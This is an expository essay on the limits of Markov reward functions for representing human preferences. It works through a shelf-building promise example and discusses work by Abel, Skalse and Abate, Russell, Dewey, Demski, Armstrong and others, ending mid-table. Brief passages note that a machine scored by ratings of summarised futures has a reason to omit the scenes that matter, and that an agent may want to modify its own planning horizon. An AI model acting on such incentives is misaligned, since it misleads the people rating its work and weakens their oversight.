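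Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this: one takes action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right, and the other does the reverse. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat one action are optimal as well, even though they fail the task. The task can also be stated as an ordering of policies, with the two that succeed above the two that fail, or as an ordering of trajectories, with "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" above "1 then 1" and "2 then 2". No Markov reward produces either ordering. Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor makes no difference.

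In the woman's table, a promise with a hand-built shelf and no promise with a machine-built one are both better than the two mixed cases. The value of each step lies in how it combines with the other.

In another counterexample, an agent starts in the left state, and the only acceptable policy takes action 2 there and action 1 in the right state. But action 2 keeps the agent on the left, so a policy that takes action 2 in both states leads to exactly the same events, and no reward can separate the two. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* replies that this is not a failure of reward. In its framework, a preference between policies has to come from a preference between the histories they produce, so nobody can prefer one of two policies that always produce identical histories. In the earlier counterexample, "1 then 2" and "1 then 1" are different histories, so the paper instead finds a violation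 of temporal $\gamma$-indifference.

The reply is sound if utility ranges over what happens. But a person may also care what the machine would have done in a situation that never arose, and no function on trajectories can express that preference, with or without memory. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* raises a related difficulty. Suppose the machine drills into the bedroom wall without checking for cables and hits none. It is unclear whether its trajectory should count as good because of how it turned out or bad because of the risk. An expected utility over trajectories can handle this by giving a low value to the trajectories where the drill hits a cable, which makes careless drilling a bad gamble. But a person who rates the single trajectory that occurred may well be rating the gamble rather than the outcome.

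Abel and colleagues estimated how often no reward can express a task by generating small random environments, by default with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Such an environment has $3^4$, or 81, deterministic policies. For each data point they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, usually two, and used linear programming to check whether some reward made exactly those policies optimal. They then varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly all settings, no reward could express some of the tasks. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew and as the policies in a set became less alike. It was higher under a looser standard, in which acceptable policies only had to be nearly optimal and better than all the others.

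So inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. But a random pair of policies is a poor model of what a person wants, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends probably depend on their choice of environments. We can't infer from the experiment what share of human preferences are inexpressible.

Given an environment and a task written as a list of comparisons, linear programming takes polynomial time to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. In the shelf example, the program would require $R(s_1,\text{hand})$ to be both greater and less than $R(s_1,\text{machine})$, so it would have no solution. But this check needs the comparisons as input, and a machine that is still learning what she wants doesn't have them.

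Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. In their example, the task is to take action 1 in one state and action 2 in another. In one environment, this keeps the agent in the first state and moves it out of the second, and in the other, the effects are reversed. A reward on states that favours one of the two states therefore makes this behaviour optimal in one environment and suboptimal in the other.

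### Trade-offs, risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, looked at three families of tasks that people might plausibly want, and required a reward to rank all policies correctly. Requiring only that the right policy be optimal would make the question trivial, since any policy that picks one fixed action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. In the shelf example, the best evening in the woman's table is one where she makes a promise and keeps it, and a reward of 1 for promising and 1 for building by hand makes that evening optimal. But the same reward gives the wrong result on every evening without a promise, and the machine doesn't control whether she makes one. Skalse and Abate also argue that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so the reward has to rank the others correctly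 too.

The first family of objectives combines several rewards, such as one for each person in a household. One could maximise the worst-off person's reward, put one person's reward first and use another's only to break ties, or maximise one reward once another has reached a threshold. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express such an objective only if the objective is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, none of these three examples meets that condition. The result extends a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that if a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs.

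Some of these objectives can't be reduced to rewards on states even if the state includes memory. Suppose one policy earns 1 for the woman and 0 for her daughter, and another earns 0 for the woman and 1 for her daughter. If we score a policy by the lower of the two expected rewards, each scores 0. A policy that tosses a coin between them gives each person an expected reward of one half, so it scores one half. The gamble is better than both of its outcomes, which is impossible if the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. So this objective can't be expressed as a utility function on trajectories. If we instead took the lower of the two totals on each trajectory and then averaged, it could be, and a memory of the two running totals would be enough to reduce it to rewards on states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* similarly shows that maximising one expected reward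 subject to a limit on another can violate both independence and continuity.

Many people are averse to risk and would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists model this with a concave function of the total, under which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then their totals differ only in zero point and unit. The total of one Markov reward therefore cannot be a concave function of another's total, except in trivial cases.

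The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment rules out. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where a reward can express any transformation of the total. This is possible because only one route leads to each state of a tree, so the state already records the past. In other environments, adding the running total to the state also lets a reward express any such transformation, though the total can take a very large number of values.

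The remaining family concerns what is possible. Suppose the woman wants to be able to take the shelf down without damaging the wall, though she has no plans to do so. She values an option she may never use, and two trajectories with the same visible events can differ in whether she has it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and give the example that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the environment's transition function as well as on the state and action. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express the task, for instance by penalising every state from which there is no way back. But unless the dependence on the environment is trivial, no single ordinary reward works in all environments. A list of fixings that come cleanly out of the plaster in her daughter's room may be wrong for a brick wall. Remembering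 the past doesn't help, because the missing information is whether the fixings could be removed from the wall without damaging it.

### What memory costs

A Markov reward can represent any expected utility over trajectories if the state includes everything that matters about the past. In the extreme case, the state is the entire history so far, and the trivial reward $r(t;h)$ becomes a Markov reward. The standard reply to results about path dependence is therefore that nobody needs a utility function on trajectories. But this leaves the question of what the state contains. Abel and colleagues keep the state space fixed for this reason, observing that if the reward may depend on history, one has to ask whether the state space should change as well.

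The reply also works only if the designer knows what the state needs to record. In the shelf example, we knew to add a bit for the promise because we had already read her table. A designer thinking about tools and tidiness might instead add one bit for whether the drill is back in its box and another for whether anybody has vacuumed. There would be four times as many states, but the proof against Markov rewards would still apply because neither bit records the promise. This doesn't settle whether a machine could find the missing bit from her behaviour.

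Sometimes the person remembers something the machine doesn't. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* allows for a designer who observes more than the agent and gives it rewards. The woman knows whether she promised, so she could score each evening correctly, even if the same action might then earn 10 one day and 6 another in states the machine can't tell apart. But a machine that has to infer her utility function doesn't get those scores.

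Adding facts about the past to the state also enlarges the state space. Recording $n$ true-or-false facts multiplies the number of states by $2^n$, so tracking ten separate promises makes the state space 1,024 times as large, and tracking thirty makes it more than a billion times as large. Recording the whole history enlarges it even more, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt that rewards on histories are a reasonable target for learning.

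The factor $2^n$ is the worst case. A planner that lists every state has to list $2^n$ times as many, but a neural network can take ten bits as ten more inputs. How much the machine has to learn depends on how the facts interact. If each promise affects only its own shelf, it has to learn a few numbers per promise, but if any combination of promises can have its own value, it has to learn about 1,024 combinations. If only the number of promises still open matters, a counter with 11 values can replace the ten bits.

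### Reward machines

A reward machine is a way of adding memory without redesigning the model of the physical world. Skalse and Abate credit the idea to Toro Icarte and colleagues. It is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of stages that moves from one stage to another when certain events occur. The current stage determines which rewards apply. For the shelf example, three stages are enough:

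| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | She promises | Promise open | 0 |
| No promise | She builds the shelf | Finished | 6 |
| No promise | The machine builds it | Finished | 8 |
| Promise open | She builds the shelf | Finished | 10 |
| Promise open | The machine builds it | Finished | 0 |

If no event listed in the table occurs, the stage stays the same and the reward is 0. The planner works with pairs of a physical state and a stage. The reward is Markov again over these pairs, so standard algorithms apply. The undiscounted sum of the rewards reproduces her four utilities.

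The number of stages depends on the task, not on how long it takes. If she promises at breakfast and the building starts at six, the automaton stays in "promise open" through the hundreds of physical steps in between. The automaton is also easy to read and correct. If her daughter can release her from the promise, we add one transition from "promise open" back to "no promise". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points to a similar device, the reward bundle, and suggests that its extra axiom could be restated to hold only once such an automaton is part of the state.

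An automaton with a fixed number of stages has limited memory. It can count open promises up to ten if it has a stage for each number, but it can't keep an exact count with no upper bound. It also needs a detector for the event "she promises". The table supplies that event as a label, but a machine with a microphone would have to recognise it from speech, which may take more work than the rest of the system.

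Someone also has to supply the stages, or an algorithm has to learn them. Some work on learning rewards drops the usual Markov assumption, but Skalse and Abate described it in 2024 as quite limited.

### When two histories can share a state

There should be a smallest summary of the past that is enough to determine current preferences. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* gives an early construction of one. It groups histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next, and treats each group as a state. Preferences then depend on the past only through the group. But the paper notes that there may be uncountably many groups even if the environment has finitely many states.

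In July 2026, Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, worked this out in detail for problems with a finite number of periods. His decision maker chooses how much to consume in each period, and her past can change her attitudes to time and to risk, as when someone gets used to a higher standard of living. Haskell lets two histories share a state if they meet three conditions:

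- They end in the same physical state.
- The person is indifferent between them under every plan for what follows.
- If the same next step follows both, the extended histories meet these conditions too.

The last condition makes the memory usable from one period to the next, because the new group depends only on the old group and the latest step.

The same test applies to shelf-building, even though it isn't consumption. The histories "she promised" and "she didn't" end in the same physical state, but if she then builds the shelf by hand, one is worth 10 and the other 6, so they must be treated as different states. A promise made in the kitchen and one made in the hall can share a state if the room makes no difference to any later outcome. The test therefore yields two groups of histories after step 1, and one bit distinguishes them.

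Haskell proves that, under six axioms about preferences and a technical assumption, the grouped histories support a step-by-step calculation of the person's utilities. He also proves that the grouping is the coarsest possible, meaning that any other memory that supports such a calculation for the same utilities must distinguish at least the histories that his does. If the options open to the person depend only on the group, ordinary dynamic programming on the grouped states finds a policy that is optimal even among policies that use the full history. If she considers two histories equally good but the hire period for the drill has run out in only one of them, the state needs another variable for the drill.

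His test can separate histories that a machine could treat alike and still choose well. Suppose the woman could also make her promise over a cup of tea, which adds 1 to her utility however the shelf gets built. The outcomes are then worth 11 and 1 instead of 10 and 0. Haskell's conditions separate the promise with tea from the promise without it, because the two differ in value under every later plan. But her choice in step 2 is the same after both. If the machine counts the tea as a reward of 1 in step 1, it needs to remember only the promise. In general, a reward with memory can merge two histories whenever the utilities of their continuations differ only by a constant and a positive factor, because the earlier rewards and discounts can account for both.

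All these tests assume we know the person's preferences for every history and every plan that could follow it. From those preferences, we can work out what the machine has to remember. A machine that has watched her put up a handful of shelves doesn't have that information. If its records treat evenings with and without a promise as the same, the two histories are already merged, and no test applied to those records can separate them.

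## Utility over whole futures

A machine with the right memory can take account of everything that has happened so far in an episode. But people also care about things that happen after the episode or that the machine can't observe. Suppose the daughter in the shelf example is eight when the shelf goes up, and learns at twenty who really built it. The machine's record ended when the shelf went up, so it doesn't include her discovery.

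The woman's utilities already allow for this, because each of them is an average over everything that could follow. An evening on which she promised and the machine built the shelf is worth 0 to her. Suppose there is a 25% chance that her daughter finds out, and that the futures in which she does are worth −9 on average and the others 3:

$$0.25 \times (-9) + 0.75 \times 3 = 0$$

A kept promise is worth 10. Breaking it lowers the woman's utility by 7 even if her daughter never finds out, and by another 12 if she does. That last outcome is worth -9, which is below the original table's lowest value of 0 because a finer description can include worse cases.

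A utility function on trajectories can assign 0 to this evening. If the machine also emails the family a record of the job, raising the chance of discovery to 75%, the average falls to −6. Someone then has to work out a separate value in advance for the trajectory with the email. A function on whole futures stores the values −9 and 3 separately from the probabilities, so the machine can recalculate the average whenever its predictions change.

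### Films of future lives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, treats preferences as preferences over entire lives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines that you could watch two films of lives you might lead, each detailed and broad enough to amount to a virtual experience. He claims that you could then say which life you prefer, or that you are indifferent.

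He doesn't assume that people choose well. Nobody can play perfect chess, he points out, even though the board is tiny and a game is short, and the decisions in a life are far harder. Poor choices can therefore come from the difficulty of the problem rather than from inconsistent preferences. He also thinks a weaker claim is enough if the only aim is to avoid catastrophe, because people then only have to recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in detail.

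The films only define what the machine should predict, so nobody has to make them. In a passage of his book reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. The preferences cover "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future", as the book puts it in a line quoted in Li's *Free Will and Machines* (2021). A single request expresses only a small part of them. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of asking someone to fetch coffee, which doesn't mean that they should empty your bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it.

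Russell doesn't always describe the domain this way. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, writes that the classical axioms give a rational agent "a utility function on states". This may be shorthand, since decision theorists sometimes use "state" for something as complete as a whole future. But the assistance games that he helped to develop do attach rewards to single steps. *Human Compatible* names the assumption behind such sums, stationarity: if two futures begin with the same event and you prefer the first, you still prefer it once the event has happened. Russell says that rational agents need not satisfy it. (The woman does satisfy it in this wording. What her promise violates is memorylessness.)

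### Hibbard's rated futures

Bill Hibbard, who wrote *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, had published a similar idea in 2012. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard 2019) compares the two ideas and cites pages 26, 173 and 237 of Russell's book for the films. In Hibbard's design, a first agent learns a model of the environment, including the people in it, but takes no action in the world. Once it has a model of each person's preferences, a second agent takes over and acts.

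The second agent connects its models of current people to interactive visualisations of possible futures, and has each modelled person rate each future from 0 to 1. It applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each rating, then maximises the sum over everyone, so that improving the life of someone dissatisfied counts for more. For example, if the function is a square root, raising a person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.13 to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only about 0.05. Hibbard calls this a hack, but sees no good theoretical answer to how to compare people's utilities.

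The viewers are models inside the machine, so no real person has to watch the futures. But the model of the woman has to react to her daughter's discovery as the woman herself would, although she has never faced it. Her rating also reflects her current values. If the machine could persuade everyone to be satisfied with machine-built shelves, that future would get the rating people would give it before the persuasion. Hibbard leaves open how current people would rate futures in which their own values have changed.

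### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, describes an agent that doesn't know its utility function and updates its beliefs about it from experience. For each action $a$, it considers every complete interaction history $h$ up to some final time:

$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid h_{\text{now}}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

The first factor is the probability of the history if the agent takes $a$ now and follows the same rule afterwards. The inner sum averages over candidate utility functions, weighted by the probability the agent would assign to each after that history.

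In the shelf example, suppose the machine doesn't know whether the woman has promised, and treats this as uncertainty between two utility functions, each with a probability of 50%. One gives 10 to a hand-built shelf and 0 to a machine-built one. The other gives 6 to a hand-built shelf and 8 to a machine-built one. If the machine can't ask, it should leave the job to her, which is worth 8 on average. Now suppose it can ask, she answers truthfully, and the interruption lowers utility by 0.5. Dewey's formula uses the probabilities the machine would have after her answer, so asking is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 8 - 0.5 = 8.5$, and the machine asks. If it used its current 50–50 probabilities instead, a hand-built shelf would still be worth 8 after either answer and a machine-built one 4. Asking would then be worth only 7.5, so the machine wouldn't ask. *Value learners & wireheading*, a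 commentary on Dewey's paper, makes the same point with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and can check whether its customer is at home or at work.

The inner sum is a function of the history. According to the commentary, an agent that is uncertain among utility functions on histories, and updates on those histories, in effect has a single utility function on histories. The designer still has to specify $P(U \mid h)$, the rule for inferring the woman's preferences from her words and actions.

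Even a complete interaction history is not a whole future. The same history can precede a future in which the daughter finds out and one in which she doesn't, so $U(h)$ can only assign an average of the two futures' values. The machine can still choose well with that average if the probabilities behind it are right, but the function doesn't contain the separate values of −9 and 3.

### What the larger domain includes

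The main argument for defining utility over whole futures is that they include everything a person might care about, even the lives of people the machine never meets. A whole future also determines the states, trajectories and interaction histories within it. Any utility function on one of those domains therefore defines one on whole futures, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Utility over whole futures can even capture some preferences about things that never happen, such as the woman's wish to be able to take the shelf down without damaging the wall. A whole future includes what the wall is made of and how deep the fixings go. Given the laws of nature, these facts determine whether the shelf would have come off cleanly. Similarly, if the future includes the machine's program, it determines what the machine would have done on an evening that never happened.

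One drawback of this generality is that some utility function over whole futures can fit any behaviour. The generality also makes the function much harder to learn or even to write down.

### Too many futures, and too long

Suppose a model describes the world by ten yes-or-no facts, and an episode has twenty steps. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible states, so a utility function on states has 1,024 values. A future is a sequence of twenty states, which gives $2^{200}$ possible futures, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. If a billion people had each watched one future per second since the Big Bang, they would have seen about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them.

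*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's response to *Human Compatible*, objects that neither people nor the most powerful computer we could build could compare all physically possible lives. Someone therefore has to narrow down the possibilities and abstract from them, and it is unclear where the abstraction should start.

The number of possible futures rules out learning a separate value for each one, but not learning a function with some structure. AssistanceZero, for example, handled more than $10^{400}$ possible houses because its network predicts the goal one cell at a time. Russell's films don't provide such structure, because a preference between two complete lives doesn't show which of their many differences mattered.

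There is a more immediate problem with the films. A film of sixty years of life takes sixty years to watch at normal speed. Anything shorter is a summary, and whoever makes the summary decides what the viewer judges. If the film of the broken promise stops when the shelf goes up, the woman has to guess whether her daughter will find out, and rates it at 0. If it adds a scene of the daughter finding out at twenty, the rating drops to −9, and if it makes clear that she never does, the rating rises to 3. If the film leaves out the promise, the woman may give it 8. A machine that makes the films and aims for high ratings therefore has a reason to leave out the scenes that matter. (A film could also show things for which she has no concepts.)

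A future may also have no end. Hibbard and Dewey both use a final time. A ten-year horizon would exclude the daughter's discovery at twenty, which is twelve years away, and the broken promise would be worth 3 instead of 0. A discount factor of 0.9 per year would include the discovery but reduce its loss from 12 to about 3.4.

A horizon that moves forward with the agent creates another difficulty. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a hedonist who cares only about the next three years. He plans to take out a loan due after three years and spend it all on pleasure. But in two years he will care about the three years after that and start to worry about the debt. This spoils the plan by his present standards, so he would like to stop his future self from worrying. An agent that looks $N$ steps ahead likewise has a reason to modify itself to look only $N-1$ steps ahead at the next step, $N-2$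 at the step after that, and so on.

Some preferences can't be captured with a finite horizon, however long it is. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) gives the example of a button that you can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, no matter when, and never pressing it is worth −10. With a horizon of 100 days, pressing it on day 101 counts the same as never pressing it. A program with no horizon could check each day in turn and return 10 when it finds a press, but if nobody ever presses the button, it would search forever. A computable utility function must be able to approximate its value from a finite part of the future, so later events can make only a small difference, but here a single press in the distant future makes a difference of 20.

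### Utility on propositions

These difficulties assume that a utility function needs complete futures as inputs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory that doesn't. Utility, which they call desirability, attaches to propositions such as "the machine builds the shelf". If two propositions $X$ and $Y$ can't both be true, and at least one of them has a positive probability, then

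$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

The desirability of a coarse proposition is the average of the desirabilities of its finer cases, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the four cases in the shelf example have these probabilities:

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| She promised and builds it by hand | 0.4 | 10 |
| She promised and the machine builds it | 0.1 | 0 |
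| She made no promise and builds it by hand | 0.2 | 6 |
| She made no promise and the machine builds it | 0.3 | 8 |

The desirability of "the machine builds the shelf" is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 8}{0.1 + 0.3} = 6$$

The desirability of a proposition that covers both cases lies between the desirabilities of the two cases, 0 and 8. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, states this as a condition on preferences. If $A$ and $B$ are incompatible and $A$ is preferred to $B$, then "$A$ or $B$" ranks between them.

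We can split the second row further, into a case where the daughter finds out (probability 0.025, desirability −9) and one where she doesn't (0.075 and 3). Their average, weighted by probability, is still 0. We could then divide the first case by how she finds out, and so on. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that this division never ends, so the theory contains no complete futures. The desirabilities only have to be consistent at whatever level of detail the person considers.

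In this framework, a film's summary of a future is a proposition, and a viewer's rating of it is a desirability. The woman's rating of 0 for the short film is then a correct evaluation of a proposition that is true in many futures, rather than a flawed attempt to rate one particular future.

But a desirability combines her values with her beliefs. Her desirability of 0 for a broken promise assumes a 25% chance of discovery. If the machine has information about an email that raises the chance to 75%, it needs her separate values for being discovered (−9) and not being discovered (3) to calculate the new average of −6. So the machine still needs a finer description, though not a complete one, wherever its predictions differ from hers in ways that matter.

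A desirability is also the value of a piece of news, which can differ from the value of an action. In the table, the overall probability of a promise is 50%. If the woman learns only that the machine builds the shelf, the probability falls to 25%, because she usually keeps her promises, and the desirability is therefore 6. If the machine takes over the job whether or not there was a promise, the probability stays at 50% and the expected utility is only 4. A machine that uses desirabilities to choose actions therefore has to distinguish between learning that something is true and making it true.

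### Demski's case against utility on worlds

Demski uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to argue against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent's preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and that function is computable. He rejects all three claims but remains within Bayesian decision theory. He starts with the propositions an agent can think about, so he treats tables and chairs as no less basic than quarks. He finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

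His approach avoids the endless search in the button example. The agent doesn't have to read a whole future to find out whether it ever presses the button. It only needs a probability that it will, which it updates every day. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance of never pressing the button, a 25% chance of pressing it on day 1, 12.5% on day 2, and so on, halving each day. The expected utility is 0 at the start. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing the button falls to one third and the expected utility to −3.3. After two such days, these fall to one fifth and −6. All of these figures are easy to compute, even though the utility of an endless future isn't. (An agent with these preferences would of course press the button immediately.)

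A review published alongside Demski's essay accepts that tying preferences to fundamental physics is a problem, because the utility function's domain would have to change whenever the physics did. But it objects that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hints at a solution, since someone still has to specify the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities change with new observations.

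The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and gives a version of the button example in which Demski's approach runs into an uncomputable quantity too. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random at the start, and the button gets pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. We can compute the probability of any finite sequence of days by running the possible programs for that long. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is the probability that a random program halts, and no algorithm can compute that number to arbitrary precision, so expectations about propositions can be uncomputable, just as utilities of worlds can.

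Demski's preferred version relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. This version gives up exact answers and requires only that the agent's expectations can't be exploited too easily. Demski acknowledges that if delaying pressing the button has a real benefit, such an agent may delay forever while always expecting to press it eventually. The people who built the agent might well object, and he considers this an unsolved alignment problem.

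*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives a separate argument for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The paper requires that a theory can represent every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about the agent itself, and that it leave out events the agent considers impossible. The older theory of the statistician Leonard Savage uses preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. In the shelf example, these include an act that leads to a kept promise even in a state where the woman never made one. The paper argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does better because it doesn't force the agent to consider such cases.

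### Partial preferences over small models

Savage himself applied his theory to "small worlds", such as the decision whether to break another egg into an omelette. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, thinks each of a person's preferences covers a situation about this small. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about his research plan, gives the example of someone going to the cinema who wants to invite a friend. The person's mental model contains the film, themselves and whether the friend is there. Almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting the comparison. Armstrong calls this a partial preference.

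He plans to find these internal models first and then combine the partial preferences into a utility function. By default, he adds preferences about the world together. In the shelf example, two partial preferences explain all of the woman's choices in step 2. In one model she considers only who does the work, and a machine-built shelf is better by 2. In the other she considers only whether she keeps a promise, and keeping it is better by 12. Without a promise, having the machine build the shelf is therefore better by 2. After a promise, building it herself is better by $12 - 2 = 10$. These differences match those in her table, although neither model contains a complete evening, let alone a complete future.

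Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity as more fragile, and combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one, rather than adding them. If the woman wants to be someone who keeps her word, her preference may be one of these. The person's preferences about how to resolve such conflicts can also override the defaults.

In Russell's thought experiment, a person watches the film and reports her preference, but Armstrong thinks she may not have one yet if she has never considered the future it shows. For example, if an elected leader starts to behave in an authoritarian way, people can classify this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as part of the normal democratic process, which they should put up with. The situation has features of both, and people who have never considered it have no settled preference. If Armstrong is right, the film helps to create the preference,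 and the choice of scenes influences what it will be. Armstrong concludes that we should avoid futures in which our moral categories start to break down, because a large loss seems more likely there than a large gain.

He still wants to end up with a utility function. Partial preferences can contradict one another and change over time, and he expects pressure towards consistency to change them anyway, in directions nobody controls. A utility function would give the machine a stable target.

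### Inferring some values from others

A machine also needs a way to evaluate futures that no one has rated or faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He gives the example that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show this by running away from one. Statistics about other people can help with common cases, such as predicting someone's taste in music. They are less useful for highly personal situations and can't help with events that have never happened.

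But we can also predict what strangers want. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron, yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because he presumably values his health. Many values are instrumental in this way, meaning that people value one outcome because they expect it to lead to another. If a machine has learned that Miriam wants to avoid the flu and that she believes a vaccine would help, it can infer that she values being vaccinated. It can also infer from her vaccination that she wants to avoid the flu.

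De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as its intrinsic value $r(o)$, plus its expected effect on each other outcome $x_i$ that it influences:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

In the simple version, the impact is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value from $x$:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) = {}&\left[V(x)P(x\mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\right]\\ &- \left[V(x)P(x\mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid \neg o)\right]\end{aligned}$$

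To avoid confusing news with effects, he adds that the probabilities should describe what would happen if someone brought $o$ about.

With this formula, the machine can estimate how bad it would be for the daughter to find out about the broken promise, even though it will never see this happen. Suppose it has learned that her continued trust is worth 20 to the woman and the loss of that trust 0. The discovery would lower the probability that the trust lasts from 90% to 30%. Its impact is therefore $20 \times 0.3 - 20 \times 0.9 = -12$, which matches the difference between the futures worth −9 and 3 without anyone having to rate either future.

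De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary utility functions obscure this structure. They can represent that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of the flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because it helps her avoid the flu. A machine that infers rewards from her behaviour may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no reason to suggest another way to avoid the flu. He knew of no inverse reinforcement learning method that represents such a hierarchy of values, and his own formula is an untested proposal.

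The formula uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they think it has a negligible effect on their health, and leaves open whether a machine should help this person smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the facts. The same question arises in the shelf example if the machine knows about the email to the family and the woman doesn't.

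The formula also needs the intrinsic values as inputs. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone values their health. But breaking the promise is a loss of 7 for the woman even if her daughter never finds out. A machine given only the value she places on her daughter's trust would predict no loss from a broken promise that stays secret.

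## Values that depend on the path or the process

A broken promise lowers the woman's utility by 7 even if her daughter never learns of it, and the state of the finished shelf doesn't explain the loss. This is a path-dependent value, meaning that she ranks the same end state differently depending on what came before it. Russell's lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* list "memory-laden" preferences among the features of real people, although the reward in the same slides is a function of a single transition.

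Some path-dependent values need a richer domain than others. The table lists four kinds and the simplest domain that can represent each, assuming that the state contains only physical things, as in the shelf example.

| What the value depends on | Case | Poorest domain that can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier event | A promise to build the shelf by hand | Trajectory |
| The manner of doing something | Doing the work oneself | Rewards on states and actions |
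| The order of events | A life that improves instead of declining | Trajectory, including how the events are connected |
| The chances | A coin flip between two children | Trajectory if it records the flip, otherwise a domain that includes chances |

### Effort, consent and the shape of a life

To account for the promise, a utility function has to range over trajectories, or over states with a bit of memory added, because the promise reverses which way of building the shelf is better. A liking for one's own work requires neither. Suppose a neighbour enjoys carpentry and gives 9 to a shelf he builds himself and 5 to the same shelf built by a machine, whatever happened earlier. A reward on the building step can express this preference because who does the work is part of the action, but a function on the final state alone cannot.

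Consent also concerns how an action is done, but judging whether it was given can require memory. If the machine asks permission and drills in the same step, a reward function can treat drilling with permission and drilling without it as two different actions. If it asked yesterday, today's drilling looks the same whether or not the woman agreed. She may also have changed her mind overnight, so the model has to keep her latest answer, not just the fact that she once agreed.

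In 1991 the philosopher David Velleman compared two lives with the same total well-being. One begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins well and gets worse. The improving life seems better. If its well-being is 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four successive periods, and the declining life has the same numbers in reverse, both add up to 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the improving life gets 16.3 and the declining one 18.1, so ordinary discounting favours the declining life.

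It is easy to add a simple preference for improvement by including the change in well-being in the reward for each transition. The improving life then gains 6 and the declining one loses 6. But Velleman thinks the order matters because of how the events are connected. He describes two lives that each contain ten years of marital trouble followed by contentment. In one, the couple divorce, and the happiness comes from a new marriage. In the other, the same marriage matures, and the happiness grows out of the bad years. If well-being is the same in both lives every year, no function of the yearly levels can distinguish them. A utility function on trajectories can, provided the trajectory records where the happiness came from.

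*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions promise-keeping and narrative coherence as preferences that reward functions can't easily express unless someone designs the state's features carefully.

### One treat and two children

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, imagine a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think that a lottery should decide, even though it would be just as good for one patient to get the kidney as for the other. The economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind in 1967 against Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Suppose that two states of the world are equally likely and determine who would win a lottery:

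| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 2 gets the kidney |
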